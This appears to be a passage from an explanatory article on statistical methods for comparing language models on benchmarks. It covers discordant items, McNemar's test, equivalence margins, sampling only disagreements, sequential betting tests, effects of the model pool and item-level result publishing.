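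Opposite verdicts can cancel out and leave a ranking unchanged. If one model wins 60 of 100 comparisons and 9.2% of the verdicts reverse at random, it still wins about 58. But the reversals in Jha's data did not cancel completely. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, enough to reorder close competitors. Jha estimates a 28% chance that such a switch would move at least one model on a six-model leaderboard, and an 86% chance with ten models spread over the same range.

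Errors in the verdicts don't cancel out in a list of the individual comparisons that one model lost, because each verdict is considered separately. Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem either. The three models that Jha tested agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points.

### Dependence on the model pool

Adding or removing a model can change which items a test contains and therefore which model wins. Suppose a third model, T, takes the 1,000-item test with A and B. T gets 750 of the 850 items that both A and B get right, 30 of the 60 that only A gets right, 35 of the 40 that only B gets right, and 10 of the 50 that both get wrong. Its overall score is 82.5%. The table shows how A and B score if the tester keeps only the items that some models in a chosen pool get right and others get wrong.

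| Model pool | Items kept | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 60% | 40% |
| A and T | 175 | 74% | 77% |
| B and T | 145 | 90% | 72% |
| A, B and T | 210 | 76% | 67% |

B overtakes A when the pool contains A but not B, even though none of the three models' answers change. When the pool contains both, A must stay ahead, because the tester removes only items on which A and B have the same result. The absolute scores still change with the pool.

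*OpenTWBench*, a test of knowledge about Taiwan, shows how being in the pool puts a model at a disadvantage. According to *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), the published test contains the 1,696 of 2,665 items that at least one of seven pool models got wrong. One model outside the pool scored 72.0% on the full set, slightly below the pool's average of 73.2%. On the published set it scored 59.0%, slightly above the pool's 57.9%. The outside model moved ahead because it had failed about 5% of the removed items, while the pool models had passed all of them. The effect was small enough that, when the developers left out each pool model in turn, the held-out models kept the same order as on the full set.

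Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model can't gain from voting in a common kind of filter, which keeps an item if fewer than half of the pool's models solve it. A model's vote matters only when the others' votes leave the item right at the threshold. In that case, the item stays if the model fails it and is removed if the model solves it.

In simulations with published results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 points in a pool of eight and by 0.39 in a pool of 96. With eight models, 1.24 points of the penalty remained when Li scored the models on their answers to reworded prompts, which had not been used in the filtering. Relatives of pool models can also score lower. When four of the eight models came from one family, other members of that family scored 0.66 points lower than with a more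 varied pool. These penalties are small compared with the effect Phang and colleagues found when a single model filtered a test, which usually lowered that model's rank on the test by several places.

MMLU-Pro is a real example. Its developers removed MMLU questions that more than half of a pool of eight models had answered correctly, and four of the eight were versions of Llama 2 or close relatives. Li ranked many models on all the MMLU questions and again on those that MMLU-Pro kept. More pairs changed order than on random subsets, but mostly among models that scored close to guessing. Among the stronger models, excluding descendants of the pool models, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as random subsets would produce. When Li included those descendants, 36 reversals were statistically reliable, and in every one the model that fell behind descended from Llama 2. People also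 reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions after the filtering, so the pool may not be the only cause.

### Searching many subsets

A tester who compares two models on enough subsets of items will find a large gap somewhere by chance. The 1,000 items on which P and Q were tested could be sorted into 20 topics of 50 items, with five discordant items in each topic. Since the models are identical, the chance that all five favour the same model in a given topic is 1 in 16, and that model would then lead by 10 points on the topic. The chance of such a gap in at least one of the 20 topics is 72%.

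The same thing happens with significance tests. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Liu and colleagues ran McNemar's test on all 435 pairs of the top thirty systems on SWE-bench Verified, and 194 pairs differed significantly. Only 41 did after a correction that keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. If no two systems had really differed, about 22 pairs would still have differed significantly before the correction, so most of the 194 differences are probably real, even though most can't be confirmed individually after it.

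Testing items one at a time makes the problem worse, because there are more tests and less evidence for each. Zhong and colleagues had ten pretraining runs of each model size, but when they used a standard correction that limits the share of false discoveries, they could not confirm any items on which the largest BERT was worse than the next largest. They got the 1.2% figure with their own method, which estimates how many such items exist without identifying them.

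Trying many subsets can produce false claims about how far apart two models are and which one scores higher. The order is most at risk when the models are nearly tied. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) studied pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other on five benchmarks. Random halves of a benchmark, matched to the whole for topic and difficulty, typically reversed the order of 11% to 35% of these pairs.

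Zheng and Yang then selected the half of each benchmark's items on which success depended least on a model's family, after adjusting for ability. They used some developers' models to choose the items and other developers' models to compare the scores. On MMLU-Pro, this selection reversed the order of 47% of nearly tied pairs, compared with 18.5% for random halves. It also reversed far more near ties than random halves did on three of the other four benchmarks, but not on Winogrande. Across all pairs of models from different families, not just near ties, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order. A tester who tries enough subsets could therefore put either of two nearly tied models first, but would find it much harder to reverse a wide gap.

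## Sound comparisons from disagreement data

Only the discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, show which of two models is more accurate on a test. Testers can distort the comparison by selecting these items badly or drawing the wrong conclusion from them, but standard statistical methods can prevent most of these mistakes. The simplest method applies when both models have taken the whole test.

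### McNemar's test

McNemar's test dates from 1947 and checks whether discordant items split more unevenly than chance would explain. If two models are equally accurate, a discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other. When only the first model gets *b* items right and only the second gets *c* right, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

On the 1,000-item test where A alone gets 60 items right and B alone gets 40, McNemar's statistic is (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40), or 4.0. Its square root is 2.0, so the result is two standard errors from an even split. The *p*-value is 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

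An exact version of the test treats the discordant items as coin tosses and gives a *p*-value of 0.057, just above the threshold. The evidence is therefore borderline, and a tester should choose the version before seeing the result. Kotawala found a real case on HellaSwag, where gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 items and the two versions give *p*-values of 0.049 and 0.054.

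Treating A's 91% and B's 89% as scores from separate samples gives weaker evidence of a difference, only 1.5 standard errors with a *p*-value of 0.14. That calculation allows for the possibility that one model received easier items, which can't happen when both take the same test.

The test leaves out the 900 items on which A and B have the same result, but its conclusion covers all 1,000 because those items add nothing to the gap between the models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing them leaves the strength of the evidence unchanged. For A and B, removing them makes both the gap and its standard error ten times as large, with the standard error rising from 1 point to 10.

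Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact version of the test to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it worse. They ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 items from six benchmarks. Four changes that should make no difference in theory, including a simple rerun and a move to other hardware, altered the result on 1.3% to 2.8% of items, and the test flagged none of the four. The direction of the altered results matters as well as their number. Of two model versions that used 8-bit numbers in different parts of the computation, one altered 8.7% of results and lost no accuracy, while the other altered 9.0% and lost 0.79 points (*p* = 0.00002).

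They also report that the test can detect a loss of 0.3 points with confidence, but the evidence is weaker. Their rule flags a model if any of three ways of combining the benchmarks gives a *p*-value below 0.05, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. For the version of Llama-3.3 70B that lost 0.29 points, the smallest of the three *p*-values was 0.025, or 0.075 after correcting for three tests.

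Items on which the models agree add computation but no evidence, so Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and removed items whose result never varied. This cut the test from 12,032 items to 6,807 and kept 86% to 89% of the items whose results changed in two compressed versions. The shorter test may slightly understate the damage from compression because it leaves out items the original always solves, where any change is a loss.

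A tester can also work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. At a discordance rate of 10%, a paired test needs about 1,950 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap, while the formula for separate samples gives about 3,530. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the formula for separate samples typically gave 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. Still, 11 of the 40 tests had too few items for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one displayed. These included all seven pairs within two points of each other and none of the pairs more than five points apart.

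Two mistakes can lead to underestimating how many items a comparison needs. The first is to take the number of items per group from a calculator meant for two separate groups and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models. This gives only about half the items needed (515 instead of 1,028 in Kotawala's example). The second is to treat related items as independent. The models ranked fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro are 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent items would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap is concentrated in certain subjects, and allowing for this raises the requirement to 13,621 items, more than the test contains. That estimate is rough because there are only 14 subjects.

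### Testing for equivalence

Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equally good, because the test may have had too few items to detect one. On 100 items, identical models and models several points apart can both produce a *p*-value of 0.5.

To show equivalence, a tester must first declare a *margin*, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The primer *Equivalence Tests* describes the usual procedure, in which the tester then runs two one-sided tests. The first is used to reject the possibility that the first model is worse by at least the margin, and the second to reject the possibility that it is better by at least the margin. If both possibilities are rejected, the tester concludes that the gap lies within the margin. With the usual 5% level for each test, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the gap fits between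 minus the margin and plus the margin.

For A and B, that interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so they are equivalent at a margin of four points but not at two. Their difference is also significant by the chi-squared version of McNemar's test, which is consistent with equivalence at four points because a real difference can be too small to matter.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives a formula for the number of items such a test needs:

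*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* / *m*)²,

where *d* is the discordance rate and *m* is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and the 0.842 from a target of an 80% chance of success. For GPTQ and AWQ on GSM8K, *d* is 0.1766. With a margin of two points, or 0.02, the formula gives 2,730 items, while the experiment used 1,000. At that discordance rate, 1,000 items could not show equivalence even if the two scores were identical, because the 90% interval would extend 2.2 points on either side of zero.

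The formula can underestimate the number of items needed. It gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but equivalence requires both to succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time with 2,730 items and no true difference. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* uses a planning formula from drug equivalence trials that splits the risk of failure between the two tests. This replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the requirement to about 3,780 items. The original formula also assumes that the true gap is zero. If the gap is one point, it is only one point from the margin, and the requirement rises to almost 11,000 items.

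The table shows how the number of items depends on the discordance rate. The first three rows use the median rates between compressed models and their originals.

| Comparison | Discordance rate | Margin of 2 points, formula above | Margin of 2 points, 80% chance that both tests succeed | Margin of 1 point, formula above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed and original, GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 2,993 |
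| Compressed and original, GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 4,735 |
| Compressed and original, MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 8,656 |
| GPTQ and AWQ, GSM8K | 17.7% | 2,730 | 3,780 | 10,919 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU for these models but needs only about a third as many items, because the number needed depends on how often the two models differ. Halving the margin quadruples that number. Few published comparisons use enough items. Of the audit's 1,707 comparisons, 121 showed equivalence within a two-point margin, 390 showed a significant difference, and 11 of these showed both. The other 1,207 showed neither.

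### Labelling only the disagreements

McNemar's test and the equivalence test both need a grade for every item that might be discordant. Without an answer key, someone has to judge the answers, and judging only the disagreements can save most of the work.

Suppose that two models answer a large pool of prompts and give different answers on 12% of them. A tester draws 400 of these disagreements at random and has people judge them. The first model is right on 48%, the second on 30%, and neither on the remaining 22%. The gap over the whole pool is then about

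0.12 × (48 − 30) = 2.2 points.

Judging 400 disagreements gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. Judging 400 prompts drawn at random from the whole pool would give a standard error of 1.5 points, because only about 48 of them would be disagreements. Matching the smaller error would take about 3,460 random prompts.

This comparison works only if answers treated as the same would always get the same grade, which is easy to ensure for multiple-choice questions but harder for essays. The result also describes only the pool of prompts, so it applies to real use only as far as the pool represents real use. If the pool were a random sample of 10,000 real prompts, the result would still have a standard error of 0.3 points even after someone judged every disagreement.

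The estimate depends on choosing the disagreements at random. Choosing the most extreme ones, as in a MAD competition, can put the wrong model ahead. Suppose the pool of 10,000 prompts contains 1,200 disagreements, and the first model does 5 points worse than the second on the 400 most extreme but 29.5 points better on the other 800. The first model is 18 points better on average over all 1,200, but a tester who used only the top 400 would multiply −5 by 0.12, the share of prompts with disagreements, and get −0.6 points. The tester can't correct for this, because the other 800 had no chance of being selected and the tester doesn't know how the models perform on them.

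Judging only the disagreements also leaves each model's absolute accuracy almost completely unknown. The two models agree on 88% of the prompts, and those shared answers could all be right or all be wrong, so the first model's accuracy could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. The second's would always be 2.2 points lower. Judging a random sample of the agreements fixes this with little extra work. If people judged 100 of them and found 90 right, the estimate of each model's accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.7 points.

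Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, estimate a new model's absolute performance by assuming that the old model performs as well on the new data as it did before. At the device maker Medtronic, they were updating a model that checks recordings from implanted heart monitors for an irregular rhythm. The old and new models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. The old model had correctly rejected 72.7% of false alarms in an earlier study. Adding the improvement found in the 307 recordings gave an estimate of 87.5% for the new model.

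On a separate set of 1,372 fully labelled recordings, the new model scored 88.9%, close to the method's estimate. This match is only weak evidence that the old model's performance can be carried over from one set of patients to another, because the improvement differed between the two sets. The old model scored 81.4% on the separate set, so the improvement was 7.5 points, compared with 14.8 in the first set. If the old model had also scored 81.4% on the first set, the method should have returned about 96%.

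Disagreements may not even settle which model is better if the measure is something other than accuracy. Classifiers that look for rare cases often use *F1*, which is twice the number of correct positive labels divided by the sum of actual positives and predicted positives. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, of which four are truly positive. The first model calls six items positive, and the second calls only three of those six positive. They therefore disagree on three items, one of which is truly positive, so the second model is more accurate by one item. The F1 scores depend on where the other three true positives are:

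| Location of the other three true positives | First model's F1 | Second model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the four items both models call negative | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the three items both models call positive | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculate the range of F1 gaps consistent with the labels collected so far, and label items where the models agree until one model's F1 is certain to be no more than a chosen amount below the other's. They tested this on 3,200 pairs of classifiers, each on a batch of 500 items. Labelling the disagreements took 54.5 labels on average, and guaranteeing a choice within 0.01 of the better F1 took another 20.1, for a total of 74.6. The guarantee covers only the items in the batch and assumes every label is correct.

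### Weighted sampling

A tester who wants to study the most extreme disagreements can still get a fair estimate by sampling them more heavily and giving each one less weight. In the pool with 1,200 disagreements, the tester could draw 200 of the 400 most extreme and 200 of the other 800. Each sampled item then counts as two in the first group and as four in the second. If each sample is representative of its group, the first model is 10 items behind in the first sample and 59 ahead in the second. The estimated gap is (−10 × 2 + 59 × 4)/10,000, or about 2.2 points, which matches the true gap.

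*Active testing* generalises this idea. A program gives every item its own chance of selection and divides each result by that chance. Most work on active testing tries to estimate one model's performance, but Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived the best selection chances for comparing two. If *p* is an item's share of the target population, its chance of selection should be proportional to

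*p* × √(expected value of (difference in the two models' losses − overall gap)²),

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected value has to come from a guess about the right answer, usually based on the models' own probabilities. For yes-or-no questions with no information about the right answer, the method reduces to sampling at random from the disagreements. Bad guesses make the estimate less precise, but the weights keep it from being systematically wrong in large samples.

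Sawade and colleagues tested the method on spam filtering, object recognition and two regression tasks. It identified the better model as often as random sampling did, with between 60% and over 90% fewer labels. For two models, it did only marginally better than simpler versions such as sampling the disagreements at random. They also created cases with no true difference by randomly swapping the two models' predictions, and the method produced no more false alarms than it should.

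Weights can make a comparison unreliable when an item has a very small chance of selection. An item selected at a hundredth of its normal chance counts a hundred times as much, so a single mislabelled answer could decide the comparison. Mixing in some ordinary random sampling limits the weights.

### Stopping early

Testers often watch results as they come in and stop when the difference becomes significant. With an ordinary significance test, this causes too many false alarms. If a tester checks after each fifth of the items and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05, the test will wrongly find a difference between two equally good models about 14% of the time.

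Sequential tests let the tester check the results repeatedly. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes one that works like betting on discordant items. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets half the current total on the new model winning each discordant item. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new model is no better, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every item and accept the new model as soon as the total reaches 20, which can happen after as few as eight discordant items if the new model wins them all.

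This flexibility requires more items. Betting half the money on each of the 100 discordant items in the comparison of A and B would shrink it to 0.03 units, because half is too large a bet when the advantage is small. Betting a fifth each time would leave 7.5 units, still well short of 20. Kotawala estimates that a sequential test on MMLU-Pro needs about 2.15 times as many items as a single test of fixed length.

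ZayxShawn applied the test to AI agents that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. A common rule keeps any change that improves the score on a small test, here 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, this rule kept 13 to 21 useless changes per run, while the sequential test kept almost none. The guarantee applies to each change separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless changes could still accept about five. Later changes may also be tailored to the 40 reused problems, a risk the theory doesn't cover. ZayxShawn measured the true effects on 120 other problems that neither rule used.

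*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) combines sequential tests with weighted sampling. Sawade and colleagues' method needs both models' answers to every item in the pool, which is expensive for long tasks. This method instead uses a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear human preference, and runs the two models only on the selected prompts. It keeps a betting total for each model, adjusts both totals for each prompt's chance of being selected, and stops when either total is high enough. If the two models differ, the chance of naming the worse one as better stays below the chosen limit, even if the predictions are poor. The method produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full number of evaluations.

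Sequential tests on a fixed benchmark need to present items in random order. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) compared two sizes of GPT-Neo, an older language model, by revealing HellaSwag items in random order within each of ten groups of activities. After 161 items per group, the larger model was ahead by 22.8 points on average. If the hardest items come first, a model dropped early will have been scored only on those, and its average will be too low. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by estimating each item's difficulty and filling in the missing scores. The correction assumes that an item is equally hard for every model, so it would miss items that suit one model better than another.

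### Checking a list of disagreements

Sampling methods estimate an overall gap, but many testers want to know which items a model fails and why. A tester who has already picked out those failures needs other checks.

One sound way to compare the models is to run both again on the selected items and report only the new results. Averaging the old and new runs doesn't work, because some items were selected only because of bad luck in the old run. A rerun can confirm failures on those particular prompts, but new items from the same class are needed to show that the model has a weakness across that class.

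A tester who searches many topics for a difference can keep the test fair by splitting the items in two. The tester can search the first half freely, pick the topic with the widest gap, and test only that topic on the second half. The chance of a false alarm is then 5%, however many topics the tester searched, but the final test has a smaller sample.

The models used to select the items should be different from the ones being compared, and preferably not closely related to them. If that isn't possible, the selection rule should treat all the compared models the same way, for example by keeping every item on which any two of them disagree.

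Reviewers checking the answer key should look at all the items on which the two models gave different answers, without knowing which model gave which. If they check just the items that A lost, corrections can only favor A. For A and B, the items to check are the 100 discordant ones and about 20 more on which the models gave different wrong answers, since a corrected key could make one of those answers right. If each question has exactly one right answer, the models gave the same answer on every other item, so correcting the key there would change both scores equally.

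The grading program can affect a model's score more than the answer key does. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* reports that one model's accuracy on 1,000 GSM8K problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when a different program extracted the answers from the same text. The first program had rejected answers with a dollar sign in front of the number. Comparing two models with that program would largely have measured how often each wrote a dollar sign.

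### Publishing results item by item

Other people can repeat these checks only if they can see which items each model got right. Readers can't work out the discordance rate from two accuracy figures, so they can't run McNemar's test or an equivalence test. The compression audit sampled 16 public claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with item-level results for the tasks in question, and none had a margin declared in advance. The audit proposes that anyone making such a claim state a margin, test it on paired results, report the discordance rate beside the net gap, give the number of items used and the number required, and release the results for each item.

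*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that all benchmarks should routinely release item-level data in a standard format. Its public archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record includes the original item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and its score. The input and settings matter because a difference in either may be the only reason two models disagree.

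Published items can end up in training data and spoil the test. A developer could instead publish only each item's number and a 1 or 0 for each model, which is enough for McNemar's test and for counting discordant items. Checking the answer key or finding out what the failures have in common still requires the items' text, so a developer who keeps the items secret could give outside reviewers private access to them.
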